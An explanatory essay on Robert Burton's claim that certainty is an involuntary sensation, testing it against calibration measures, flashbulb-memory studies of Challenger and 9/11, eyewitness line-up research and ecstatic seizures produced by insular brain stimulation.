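# The feeling of certainty and being correct: Robert Burton's account of conviction

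## Burton's claim that certainty is a sensation

In *On Being Certain* (2008), the American neurologist Robert Burton argues that the feeling of certainty is a sensation that the brain produces involuntarily. He denies that people arrive at it by reasoning or that it proves them right. Burton thinks certainty only seems to be the last step of reasoning, though people ordinarily assume that they become convinced because they weighed the evidence and found it good.

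Burton studied medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, became chief of neurology at the city's Mount Zion hospital at 33, and has published three novels. He told Jonah Lehrer, in *The Certainty Bias*, that he had long wondered why so many physicians recommend unproven and even risky treatments because they "know" that these work. Greed or ignorance did not seem to explain it, since many of these doctors were capable and well-meaning. After some years he began to suspect a biological component. He added that he seldom feels unequivocally right about anything.

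Burton calls this sensation the "feeling of knowing". He uses the term for certainty, rightness, conviction and correctness, and it matters little to him whether these are separate sensations or shades of one. Memory researchers use "feeling-of-knowing judgment" more narrowly, for a person's prediction that they will recognise an answer they cannot now recall. "Feeling of certainty" is therefore a less ambiguous name for what Burton means.

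### A thought and the sense that it is right

Burton begins by distinguishing a thought from an assessment of whether that thought is correct. A child who learns that 2 + 2 = 4 also has a sense that this answer is right. In the first chapter of *On Being Certain*, excerpted by Macmillan, Burton treats that sense as knowledge about knowledge. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition.

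In arithmetic, the thought and the assessment always occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart, so Burton looks for cases where one occurs without the other. A person can accept the news that a close friend has died and still feel for a while that the friend is alive. A student can learn physics without feeling that any of it is right. The feeling can also occur without the thought, as when someone with a name on the tip of the tongue feels sure of knowing it but can't recall it.

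Burton says this assessment takes place outside awareness, and only its result reaches awareness, as a feeling. People do not choose the feeling and cannot drop it at will, but they take it for a conclusion they have drawn because it comes attached to a thought, often after a spell of thinking. He offers two demonstrations that the feeling is involuntary, both of which readers can try on themselves.

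In one example, Burton asks readers to read a short paragraph at normal speed while noticing how they feel about it. It begins "A newspaper is better than a magazine" and continues that the seashore is better than the street and that, at first, running is better than walking. Birds are seldom a problem, but rain soaks in, and a rock can serve as an anchor. The sentences are in plain English, but together they make no sense until Burton supplies the word "kite". They then become sensible advice, because the newspaper is the material, the shore has wind and room, and running gets the kite into the air. Burton did not write the paragraph. *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a teaching page from Psychology Rocks, traces it to experiments on comprehension that those two psychologists published in 1972. Burton adds the question of whether the reader decided that "kite" was the explanation and, if so,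 when. Most people will find no moment of decision, and they can't recover their earlier bafflement by rereading. Burton also offers rival interpretations (a poem by a class of schoolchildren, a string of fortune-cookie mottoes) and observes that the mind resists them.

The "kite" demonstration shows well that the feeling of certainty is involuntary, but it is less clear about how much conscious checking readers do. In Salon's *The certainty epidemic*, another extract from the book, Burton writes that the unconscious has already sorted through the possibilities before the reader can look at the paragraph again. In the Macmillan chapter, readers go back and test the sentences against the new word, and become convinced at some point as they do so. The second description leaves room for a fair amount of deliberate work, and the demonstration can't show which is right because nobody times the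 readers. It also matters that the feeling of certainty is correct in this case. Anyone can confirm that "kite" is the right answer by checking it against each sentence.

Burton's other demonstration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two horizontal lines of equal length. One line has fins that fold back over it like arrowheads. The other has fins that open outwards, and it looks longer. The lines still look unequal after a viewer measures them and learns that they are equal. Burton told Lehrer that this lets people feel the split directly. They correctly think that the lines match, but they also have a disquieting sense that the thought is wrong, which logic does not remove.

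The illusion probably proves less than that. After measuring the lines, a viewer still sees them as unequal but is normally quite certain that they are equal, so the feeling of certainty seems to have changed with the evidence. The drawing does show that some products of unconscious processing persist whatever a person comes to believe, but it is only an analogy for certainty and leaves open whether certainty is one of those products.

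### The hidden layer

Burton borrows the term "hidden layer" from artificial intelligence to explain where the assessment takes place. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Information enters at one end, an answer comes out at the other, and the units in between form the hidden layer. Programmers supply the equations, but they don't set the strengths of the connections or write a rule that leads from a given input to a given answer. The strengths develop as information comes in, and a change in one connection shifts the others.

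Burton uses the brain's "hidden layer" to mean the connections among all the neurons that take part in a task. These neurons may be close together or far apart, so the layer has no single location. There, genes, neurotransmitter chemistry and past experiences, including long-forgotten ones, act on information from the senses. He thinks this is why eyewitnesses give differing accounts of the same accident. Harriet Hall, a retired family physician, infers in her Science-Based Medicine review of the book, *On Being Certain*, that people with the same information need not reach the same conclusion. The feeling of certainty also emerges from this layer, as the result of what Burton calls an "unconscious calculation of correctness".

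Burton presents the hidden layer as a metaphor and does not specify the most important details, namely what enters the calculation and how its result depends on the evidence. The metaphor also has an implication that he does not pursue in these extracts. Engineers usually train a network by letting it make errors and adjusting the connections to reduce them. A trained network tends to do well on material that resembles its training and can fail badly on anything else. If the brain's calculation of correctness forms through experience in a roughly similar way, the feeling of certainty should be some evidence of being correct in familiar situations, but rather weak evidence in unfamiliar ones.

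The opening scene of the book would then be a good example of certainty without relevant experience to support it. At a party during the first week of the Iraq war, a lawyer tells Burton he is absolutely certain that he could shoot an enemy soldier. Burton answers with a story about his father, a pharmacist, who once pointed a revolver at a robber armed with a knife, then put down the gun and handed over the money. The lawyer is unmoved and replies that he knows himself. But he has never been in anything worse than a schoolyard brawl, so he has no similar experience from which his brain could have worked out, consciously or unconsciously, what he would do.

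### What does and does not follow

Burton makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a person can feel certain without knowing, or know without feeling certain. The second is that nobody decides to feel certain. The third is that the feeling is a poor guide to whether a belief is true. The examples so far support the first two claims. Burton tends to write as if the third followed from them, for instance when he reasons in the Salon extract that feelings of certainty are sensations and that sensations are subject to perceptual illusions.

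Certainty could be an involuntary sensation, as Burton claims, and still be a reliable guide to being correct. He likens it to hunger and thirst, which keep people in touch with the state of their bodies as sight and hearing keep them in touch with their surroundings. Thirst is involuntary, and it doesn't always match the body's need for water. Salty food can make a well-hydrated person thirsty, and some old people become dehydrated without noticing. Yet for most people on most days, thirst is a good guide to when to drink. Similarly, people misjudge the lines in the Müller-Lyer drawing but judge most lengths roughly right by eye.

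If anything, a gauge is more useful when people can't control its reading at will. Drivers could learn nothing from a fuel gauge they could set by wishing. Likewise, if people could choose how certain to feel, their certainty would show only what they wanted to believe.

P(true | certain) is the share of beliefs that are true among those a person feels certain of, and P(true | unsure) is the share among the rest. Separability requires only that P(true | certain) is below 1, which one false certainty is enough to establish. Unreliability in its extreme form requires P(true | certain) to be no higher than P(true | unsure). False certainties alone can't establish this, however many there are, because it depends just as much on how often the person is right when unsure.

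Burton's statement "Certainty is not biologically possible" belongs with the weaker of these conditions. He is objecting to the leap from 99.99999 percent likely to 100 percent guaranteed, and he recommends saying "I believe" instead of "I know". A reader can accept this and still treat a strong feeling of certainty as good evidence, but not as a guarantee.

### A tension in the text, and two readings

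In the Salon extract, Burton writes that certainty arises from brain mechanisms that "function independently of rationality or reason". He later writes that the feeling grows stronger with "the likelihood of correctness, as determined by your unconscious". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a feeling whose strength follows an estimate of correctness is related to correctness, unless the estimate is worthless. The interview with Lehrer has the same problem. Burton attributes the feeling to unconscious calculations about the accuracy of a thought, but a few answers later he takes "strong exception" to the idea that hunches and gut feelings reflect the accuracy of a thought.

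Burton may mean conscious deliberation when he says "reason". The publisher's summary of his book supports this reading, since it describes feelings such as certainty as independent of "active, conscious reflection and reasoning". This would remove the contradiction, because an unconscious process can weigh evidence in its own way and the person can experience the outcome without having done any weighing. But it would also make the claim much less troubling, because the reliability of certainty would then depend on how good the unconscious estimate is, which we can't judge just from the fact that it is unconscious.

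Burton's claim has a strong and a moderate reading. On the strong reading, the feeling of certainty carries no information about whether a belief is true. On the moderate reading, the feeling reflects an unconscious estimate of whether the belief is correct, which can be informative but can also be badly wrong.

Burton's reviewers differ, apparently without noticing, on whether certainty is no guide to truth or only an unreliable one. Hall writes in Science-Based Medicine that a person's certainty "has nothing to do with how right you are". The philosopher John Campbell takes the same view in a comment on Burton's own page for *On Being Certain*, where he calls Burton "devastating" on the idea that the feeling is any guide to truth. Campbell's examples are a man with schizophrenia who is convinced that his dustbin controls the universe, and ordinary people who misremember what they were doing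 on 11 September 2001. The critic Jonathon Keats, whose review appears on the same page, takes a more moderate view. He starts from a study of students' false memories of the Challenger space shuttle disaster and compares certainty to anger or pride, feelings that "can help guide us" but don't dependably reflect objective truth.

The moderate reading fits more of what Burton recommends. He told Lehrer that hunches are tentative ideas that people must then test empirically. If hunches had no bearing on the truth, people would have no more reason to test them than to test ideas chosen at random. Burton could reply that hunches serve to motivate people, and he does hold that feelings of being on the right track reward people for pursuing ideas they cannot yet prove. That would explain why people are willing to test their hunches, but it would not explain any tendency for the hunches to pass.

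Other passages do less to decide between the two readings than they seem to. *Knowing you are right, even when you are not*, a review in The Panda's Thumb, stresses that Burton still demands evidence. It cites his criticism of the physician Andrew Weil, who tested osteopathic manipulation for ear infections, found no effect, and remained sure that there was one. That criticism requires only that a proper test outrank a feeling, which someone on either reading would accept. Burton's attack on the journalist Malcolm Gladwell for describing gut feelings as "perfectly rational" also does little to settle the matter, because gut feelings could be far from perfect and still be worth consulting.

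### Measuring whether certainty tracks the truth

People cannot tell how good the unconscious estimate is by looking inward, so researchers have to measure it. They record confidence instead of observing the feeling of certainty directly. Confidence is how likely a person, animal or machine takes its answer to be correct, as shown by a rating, a bet, a choice or an internal signal. For example, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) mentions experiments in which rats expressed higher confidence in a decision by waiting longer for a food reward. Researchers then compare confidence with accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

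Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of those answers are correct. A person whose stated confidence is higher than their accuracy is overconfident. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones, even if the stated percentages are too high or too low.

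A judge can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones but bad at matching confidence to accuracy, or the reverse. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Suppose this judge, A, answers ten questions and gets six right. Judge B also gets six right but reports 60% confidence every time.

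| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence when right | 100% | 60% |
| Confidence when wrong | 99% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 99.6% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (1 is perfect, 0.5 is none) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.392 | 0.24 |

The sensitivity figure is what Steyvers and Peters describe as an area under a curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Judge A's six correct and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs, and A gave the correct answer more confidence in all of them. Judge B gave both answers the same confidence in all 24 pairs.

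Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain the Brier score, which combines both sides in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Judge A scores 0 on each of the six correct answers and 0.99², about 0.98, on each of the four errors, for an average of 0.392. Judge B scores 0.16 on each correct answer and 0.36 on each error, for an average of 0.24. A's score is higher, and therefore worse, even though A's ratings show exactly which answers are wrong. Anyone who worked out A's habit could read "99%" as "0%" and know which answers were right. B's ratings can't be corrected this way, because they match B's accuracy on average but don't separate the errors from the correct answers.

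Sensitivity also depends on how well the judge does the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person guessing between two options. Half the answers will be correct, but only by chance, so even perfect self-knowledge could not distinguish them from the wrong ones. A low figure on a hard task may therefore reflect the task's difficulty rather than the person's lack of insight. To correct for this, researchers calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would have needed to produce the person's confidence ratings, a quantity called meta-d′, and divide it by d′, the evidence inferred from the answers themselves. A ratio of 0.7 means that the confidence ratings reflect only 70% of the evidence available for the decision.

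In these terms, the strong reading amounts to zero sensitivity. The moderate reading requires some sensitivity but is compatible with any calibration, including Judge A's. Fleming and Lau start their account of the measures with a table of four cells: sure and right, sure and wrong, unsure and right, unsure and wrong. The lawyer, the man with the dustbin and the misremembering students are at best entries in the cell for sure and wrong. Many entries in that cell could reflect terrible calibration with perfect sensitivity, as in Judge A's case, or a feeling that carries no information. Without entries from the other cells, we can't tell which.

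Psychologists have long measured how often people are right when they feel sure and when they feel unsure. Henmon, an early researcher quoted by Fleming and Lau, found that confidence and accuracy rose together on the whole, but that confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy". Later work on memory, perception and decisions has mostly supported both findings. The overall correlation counts against the strong reading as a claim about all certainty. Its defenders can reply in two ways. First, confidence ratings may not measure Burton's sensation, because people may arrive at them by reasoning about the task, as when they lower a rating because a question looks hard. Second, a correlation that holds on the whole can still be absent for particular kinds of conviction, including some that people would least like to give up.

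## The Challenger students and police line-ups: confidence in memory

Memories of hearing shocking news are a good place to look for certainty that is unrelated to accuracy, because people tend to be very sure of them and can seldom check them. In 1977 the psychologists Roger Brown and James Kulik named them "flashbulb memories", because people described the moment they learned of President Kennedy's assassination as if a camera had caught it. Brown and Kulik believed these descriptions, although they had collected them thirteen years after the assassination and had no earlier accounts to compare them with.

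Ulric Neisser, a psychologist at Emory University in Atlanta, became suspicious of flashbulb memories because of one of his own. He remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio as a boy when news of the attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted it, and rushing upstairs to tell his mother. The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* recounts that he never questioned this memory until he realized that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. Two other psychologists later pointed out that a football game was on the radio that afternoon between the Giants and the Dodgers, which were also the names of New York baseball teams. Neisser may have been wrong about little more than the sport. To find out how wrong such memories are, he needed accounts written at the time.

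### The Challenger study

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. About 23 hours later, 106 students in a psychology class at Emory filled in a questionnaire on how they had heard the news. They described this in their own words, then answered eleven questions about details such as where they were and who told them. Neisser and Nicole Harsch published the study as *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992), a chapter in a book that Neisser edited with Eugene Winograd. Harsch later reanalysed the students' accounts for her dissertation. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) sets out the original procedure and results.

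In the autumn of 1988, about 32 months after the explosion, the researchers retested 44 of the 106 students, all still at Emory. The loss of the other 62 is probably not a serious problem, because staying on campus has no obvious connection with how well someone remembered the news, but 44 is a small group. The students answered the same questions again and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("just guessing") to 5 ("absolutely certain"). Only 11 of them remembered having filled in the first questionnaire.

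Neisser and Harsch scored each new account against the old one on a scale from 0 to 7. Students could get up to 2 points each for place, activity and informant (the person or broadcast that brought the news), with 2 for a match, 1 for an answer that was close or too vague to judge, and 0 for a different answer. They could earn a seventh point by getting the time of day and the people present mostly right. The scale was lenient, since a student who named the wrong friend as the informant still got a point.

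The average score was 2.95. Three students scored 7 and four scored 6, while 15 scored 0 or 1. Yet the students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. One student, called RT in the chapter, was in her religion class when some people walked in and started talking about the explosion, according to her 1986 account. She wrote that she went to her room after class and watched the coverage on television. In 1988 she remembered sitting in her dorm room with her roommate when a news flash came on. She gave a confidence rating of 5 to every aspect of this later account that she rated, including where she was and who was with her.

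In the spring of 1989 Harsch interviewed 40 of the students and tried to bring back their original memories by asking them to picture the surroundings, go through the events in reverse order, and imagine how a friend might have heard the news. Their accounts came no closer to the first ones, and the average score fell slightly to 2.75. Then she showed the students what they had written in 1986. Even then, nobody who had given a wrong account claimed to remember the original version. "God, I don't remember having a radio!" said one who had first heard the news on the radio. Another had written about being at a travel agency and did not remember it.

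Many students preferred their newer story even with their own handwriting in front of them. One suggested that he must have rushed the first form. Another doubted that his roommate had told him, because the roommate had more or less moved in with a girlfriend by then. Others accepted that the 1986 account had to be right but said they still didn't remember it that way. These students knew their belief was well founded, yet it did not feel true, which makes them a better example of the split Burton describes than the Müller-Lyer lines. The students' reactions also suggest that their high ratings expressed a real feeling of certainty rather than politeness.

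Harsch reports no significant relation between confidence and accuracy. In the interviews the correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With only 40 people, that result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.55. A relation is also harder to detect when most of the ratings are near the top of the scale. The study shows that people can be very sure of badly wrong memories, and that this was common in one group of students. It can't show that their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, as the strong reading requires.

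### Memories of 11 September 2001

The Challenger study also didn't include a comparison with ordinary memories, but Talarico and Rubin (2003) did in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*. On 12 September 2001, they asked 54 Duke University students to record how they had heard about the previous day's attacks and to describe an everyday event from the days before, such as a party or a study session. They split the students into three equal groups and retested each group once, after one, six or 32 weeks.

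Talarico and Rubin measured consistency, or how closely the later account agreed with the earlier one. A consistent account can still be wrong, since the first account may have been wrong, but two accounts that contradict each other can't both be right. Over the 32 weeks, memories of the attacks and of the everyday event lost consistent details and gained inconsistent ones at about the same rate. But the students' belief in their memories, and the vividness of those memories, fell for the everyday event and stayed high for the attacks.

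As students lost details of ordinary events, such as a party, their confidence in those memories fell too, but their confidence in their memories of the attacks stayed the same. This is a trend in averages, and doesn't show that any student could tell which details were wrong.

For *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (2015), Hirst, Phelps and colleagues surveyed people in several American cities about a week after the September 11 attacks, and again after 11 months, 35 months and almost ten years. Of the thousands who took part at some stage, 202 completed all four surveys. The researchers compared six features of each later account with the person's first account. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was 0.63 after 11 months and about 0.60 after ten years, so nearly all the forgetting took place in the first year. Average confidence stayed above 4 out of 5 throughout.

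At ten years the correlation between confidence and consistency was 0.07. This is closer to what the strong reading predicts than any result in the Challenger study. It also comes from a larger group, though only 92 of the 202 people were asked about confidence. The result is still compatible with a modest true correlation of up to about 0.27.

Other studies have found much more accurate memories. Kvavilashvili, Mirani and colleagues, in *Consistency of flashbulb memories of September 11 over long delays*, retested 124 adults from the general population and classed only 9% of their memories as major distortions after two years, and 7% after three. They used the Challenger study's scale, and Hirst and colleagues read the three-year average off their graph as about 5 out of 7, compared with 2.75 for the Emory students. The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions.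 People are bad at remembering how they felt, for instance, and the ten-year figure of Hirst and colleagues rises to 0.65 without that question. It is therefore safer to conclude that some flashbulb memories are false, rather than most, and that confidence does little to identify the false ones.

### How a wrong memory comes to feel right

The day after the Challenger explosion, 21% of the students said they had first heard the news from television, and two and a half years later 45% did. Neisser and Harsch proposed that the students who wrongly named television had retrieved a real memory from the wrong "time slice", mistaking a memory of watching the coverage for a memory of first hearing the news. RT's case fits this explanation well, because in her 1986 account she watched television in her room after class. Much of her later memory could therefore be genuine, apart from the order of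 events.

Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, a mistake about where a remembered detail came from. It helps explain the certainty, because the picture in the person's mind may come from something they really saw. In the Challenger interviews, students with more vivid images were more confident (a correlation of 0.52), but Harsch found no sign that more vivid memories were more accurate. Talarico and Rubin point to Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's theory that people judge whether a memory is real by how much perceptual detail it has. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since things people have seen usually leave more such detail than things they have only imagined. It fails when the detail is real but belongs to another occasion.

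Retelling a memory seems to increase confidence in it. Students who told the same story in 1988 and 1989 were more confident in it, whether or not it matched what they had written in 1986. Hirst and colleagues found that people who had talked more about the attacks, or followed more of the coverage, were slightly more confident after one year and after three, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.21, but neither activity was associated with greater consistency. The correlations with confidence had disappeared by the tenth year, and people who like to talk about an event may be more confident to begin with. Still, these findings are what one would expect if repetition makes a story come to mind more easily without making it more accurate.

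Errors also tend to persist. In the same study, people were more likely to repeat an inconsistent detail in the next survey than to return to their first account, and 43% of the inconsistencies at ten years were repeats from the previous survey. But the original memory isn't always lost. Kvavilashvili and colleagues cite an earlier report on the first three years, in which about 28% of inconsistent memories reverted to the original version and another 32% changed to a third. This fits the idea that people have several real memories of hearing the news and sometimes pick the wrong one, but it fits less well with the Emory interviews, where the first version seemed permanently lost.

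People were much better at correcting their errors about public facts of the attacks. Hirst and colleagues asked where President Bush was when the attacks took place, which Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* had made widely known. Among people who joined the study in 2011, 91% of those who had seen the film answered correctly, compared with 76% of the others. There is usually no such public record of where a respondent was that morning. Someone who tells friends the wrong story will rarely hear an objection, and so has no reason to become less sure. If the brain's estimate of correctness improves through the correction of errors, as Burton's comparison with neural networks suggests, it has very little chance to improve for private memories.

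### Witnesses at a line-up

A witness to a crime also has a private memory, and may go over it many times before a trial. For years many psychologists thought that a witness's confidence was almost worthless as evidence. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) describe a 1977 experiment in which people saw two groups of five "criminals" in person, looked for them among mugshots an hour and a half later, and viewed line-ups after a week. The correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy was 0.05 for the mugshots and 0.12 for the line-ups, and neither was statistically significant.

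A correlation of this kind can be low even when confidence is informative. Suppose that half of all witnesses are 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while the other half are 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The witnesses are perfectly calibrated, and the less confident group makes three times as many errors, yet the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.25. A court would learn more from knowing how often witnesses are right when they pick out the suspect and say they are sure.

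The American psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells put the question this way in a 2017 review. In the mock-crime experiments they drew together, identifications of the suspect made with high confidence were right roughly 95% of the time or more, and those made with low confidence were right much less often. They attach this result to a first test of the witness's memory under what they call "pristine" conditions:

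- The line-up contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is known to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up does not know which person is the suspect.
- The witness states their confidence immediately, before anyone comments on the choice.

Wixted and Wells do not extend the result to confidence in court. By the time of a trial, the witness has seen the suspect's face again at the line-up, knows that prosecutors have brought charges, and has probably rehearsed the testimony. Law professor Brandon Garrett studied the trials of 161 people whom witnesses had wrongly identified and DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of these trials, the record showed that a witness had been unsure at an earlier identification.

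Feedback can produce this kind of change quickly. In a 1998 experiment, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video and then a set of photographs that did not include the culprit, so anyone who chose a face was wrong. Wells and Bradfield told some of these people that they had identified the actual suspect. Compared with people who received no feedback, they later remembered having been more certain when they chose and having had a better view. Police therefore need to record a witness's confidence before anyone reacts to the choice.

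The passage of time doesn't seem to inflate confidence by itself. *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience*, a 2025 paper, describes work by Spearing and Wade, who questioned people about the details of a mock-crime video. Participants were slightly overconfident straight after the video but underconfident after a week or a month, even though their accuracy had fallen. The study tested memory for details rather than line-ups, but its results suggest that a fading memory becomes more certain only if something happens in the interval, such as retelling or an officer's approval.

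Critics of Wixted and Wells, including Garrett and the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, reply that real line-ups often fail to meet the conditions. The officer may know who the suspect is, or the suspect may be the only one who fits the description. Wixted and Wells accept that their conclusion does not apply to police forces that have not reformed their procedures, so the two sides disagree less about memory than about how far courts can rely on the result in practice. The result is also hard to apply because experimenters usually put the culprit in half of their line-ups, whereas nobody knows how often the police have the right person.

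Some invented numbers show how much these things matter. Suppose that witnesses confidently pick a guilty suspect in 30% of line-ups, and an innocent one in 1% if the line-up is fair or 10% if the suspect stands out. Out of 1,000 line-ups, the confident identifications would be as follows:

| Guilty suspects | Line-up | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Fair | 150 | 5 | 97% |
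| 200 | Fair | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| 500 | Suspect stands out | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 200 | Suspect stands out | 60 | 80 | 43% |

The witnesses in the bottom row might feel exactly as sure as those in the top row.

### What is left of the strong reading

The line-up experiments contradict the strong reading as a claim about all certainty, because witnesses who are sure at a first line-up are right much more often than witnesses who hesitate. A defender could limit the claim to old memories that people have retold many times and never checked. The correlation of 0.07 after ten years somewhat supports this narrower claim, although it can't rule out a weak relation.

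Even there, the moderate reading better explains what goes wrong. Vivid detail, a story that comes easily to mind and agreement from other people are all reasonable signs that a memory is correct. An unconscious estimate based on them would do fairly well for a recent memory, but badly once the detail comes from the wrong occasion or the agreement comes from an officer who was only guessing. The strong reading has no comparable explanation for why confidence is informative at the line-up and much less so at the trial.

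Burton is right, though, that a person can't detect the difference from the feeling itself. A witness who hesitated at the line-up but is certain in court may feel the same as one who was certain all along. A written statement from the day of the line-up can show which witness hesitated, much as the 1986 questionnaires showed which students remembered and which only felt that they did.

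## Seizures and brain stimulation that produce certainty

The Challenger students and the line-up witnesses had some basis for their certainty, even when it misled them. In people with a rare form of epilepsy, a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain sometimes produces certainty without any such basis. Doctors have produced much the same state in a few patients by passing a small current through an electrode.

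In a focal seizure, abnormal activity begins in one part of one side of the brain and may spread. The patient is often conscious at first and notices things that onlookers can't, such as a strange smell or a wave of fear. Neurologists call this stage the aura. Emotions during an aura are usually unpleasant. Gschwind and Picard (2016), in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, put anxiety and fear at 60% of emotional experiences during seizures, and depression at 20%. In ecstatic epilepsy, the aura is blissful and often comes with a sense that everything is clear.

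### What patients report

The Russian novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky had ecstatic seizures and gave them to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*. Anil Ananthaswamy's *Ecstatic epilepsy* (2014) quotes him telling a friend that he felt in "perfect harmony with myself and the entire universe". Some leading epilepsy specialists still doubted that such seizures existed. Fabienne Picard, a neurologist in Geneva, came across Dostoevsky's descriptions while making a film about art and epilepsy, and asked her own patients whether they had felt anything similar. Some had, but they had never had a chance to talk about it in ordinary consultations, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some people experience blissful ecstasy right before a seizure*.

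Picard's patients describe warmth rising from the feet to the head, or feeling as if their body were wrapped in velvet. They feel intensely present, everything seems self-evident and coherent, and time appears to stop. Some lose the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. An aura usually lasts from a few seconds to half a minute, and never more than two or three minutes, according to *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* (Picard, 2023). It takes the same form each time in a given patient and sometimes leads to unconsciousness and convulsions.

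Gschwind and Picard found 52 cases in the medical literature up to 2016, and by 2023 Picard had identified about 30 patients. The true number is probably higher, because patients have trouble describing the experience and fear that doctors will think they are mad. But the experience can't be very common. Even religious experiences during seizures, a broader category that includes certainty of a divine presence, occur in only 0.4% to 3.1% of people with focal epilepsy, according to *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith*.

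### Whether certainty comes before bliss

Picard first thought intense happiness was the core of the experience. She changed her mind after long interviews with two patients, which she describes in *State of belief, subjective certainty and bliss* (2013). One, a 39-year-old man, compared his seizures to a continuous series of profound "aha!" moments, with a certainty that rational doubt could not weaken. The other, aged 17, was listening to several people talk during an aura when he suddenly felt that he fully understood the topic, "as an access to the solution". Picard concluded that the experience begins with an unfamiliar absence of doubt, and that serenity and bliss follow from it, as relief follows when a worry disappears.

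Later interviews in Geneva and Marseille gave this some support. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* (Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei, 2021) reports that all of roughly 20 patients described mental clarity, but not quite all described strong positive emotion. If clarity can occur without bliss, it can't simply be a by-product of bliss.

There are reasons for caution, though. Gschwind and Picard count a seizure as ecstatic only if it includes heightened awareness or clarity as well as bliss and physical well-being, so their sample may exclude patients who felt only joy. Most of the 52 cases in their table record pleasure or happiness, but only a handful mention knowledge, understanding or certainty. Earlier doctors may not have asked about these, or Picard's detailed questions may have encouraged patients to mention them. Patients also had to recall the order of events during about 20 seconds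 of an experience they found almost impossible to describe.

### Tracing the state to the insula

Neurologists used to think that ecstatic seizures came from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, because many patients had tumours or abnormal electrical activity there. But a seizure can begin in one place and cause no symptoms until it spreads to another. Picard suspected the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the lobes at the side of the brain. It is involved in interoception, the perception of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breathing and temperature. She came to focus on its upper front part, the dorsal anterior insula.

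The first evidence came from blood-flow scans. Doctors inject a mildly radioactive tracer during a seizure, and more active regions of the brain take up more of it. In two patients with ecstatic seizures, the scans showed increased flow in or near the anterior insula. But the method is too slow to establish that the seizures began there. Ananthaswamy notes that the brain needs about 30 seconds to absorb the tracer, and by then a seizure has usually spread to many regions.

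Surgeons in Marseille implanted electrodes in the brain of a 23-year-old woman whose seizures did not respond to drugs, to find out where the seizures began. During one seizure, the abnormal activity started in the inner part of the right temporal lobe and reached the dorsal anterior insula in less than a second, as her ecstatic symptoms appeared. Applying a three-second current at that spot repeatedly reproduced her usual aura. Stimulating her amygdala, a part of the temporal lobe involved in emotion, caused anxiety instead. This is good evidence about the location of her aura but weaker evidence about certainty, because she described the stimulation as causing a pleasant sensation of floating and a sweet shiver in her arms.

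By 2023, doctors had reproduced ecstatic auras in this way in at least six patients, five in Marseille and one in London, though they had published only three of the cases. All six already had ecstatic epilepsy, so years of seizures might have changed their brains in a way that made the effect possible.

In *Insular Stimulation Produces Mental Clarity and Bliss*, Nencha, Spinelli and colleagues (2022) describe a 51-year-old man with left temporal lobe epilepsy who had never had an ecstatic seizure. He did not know when doctors were stimulating his insula. He felt nothing up to 1.5 milliamps, a faint tingling in his trunk at 2, and a slight sense of falling at 2.5. In each of three stimulations at 2.7 to 3 milliamps, he became blissfully clear-headed. "Everything seems simplified," he said, and he felt able to deal with many problems at once. Surgeons later removed the front of his left temporal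 lobe but left the insula in place. He was still free of seizures 18 months later, which suggests that the insula had not been a source of them.

The man also filled in a questionnaire that researchers developed for people who take psilocybin, the drug in "magic mushrooms". He gave the highest possible ratings to being certain of an encounter with ultimate reality and to gaining insight intuitively. He scored only 19 out of 30 for positive mood, proportionally his lowest score on any section. That fits Picard's view that the certainty is more than a side effect of feeling wonderful. These are only one man's answers, but they describe a state that doctors had just produced, while the interviews relied on older memories.

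*Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, a 2026 conference abstract by Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, reports three more patients without ecstatic epilepsy in whom stimulating the insula induced ecstatic experiences. One felt as if she were with her daughter in a meadow full of flowers on a sunny day and "everything is well". Another felt at one with the whole universe, and the third reported intense serenity and happiness. The abstract counts only two earlier cases, for a total of five, and proposes that the insula may contain an "ecstatic network" that everyone has. However, none of the three descriptions includes certainty or clarity, and the electrode that produced the feeling of unity with the universe was in the posterior insula, outside the region Picard had singled out.

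### Patients in whom nothing happens

If everyone has such a network, it is hard to activate. Nencha and colleagues tested five other patients in similar conditions, and none had an ecstatic response. Picard acknowledges that there are many such patients.

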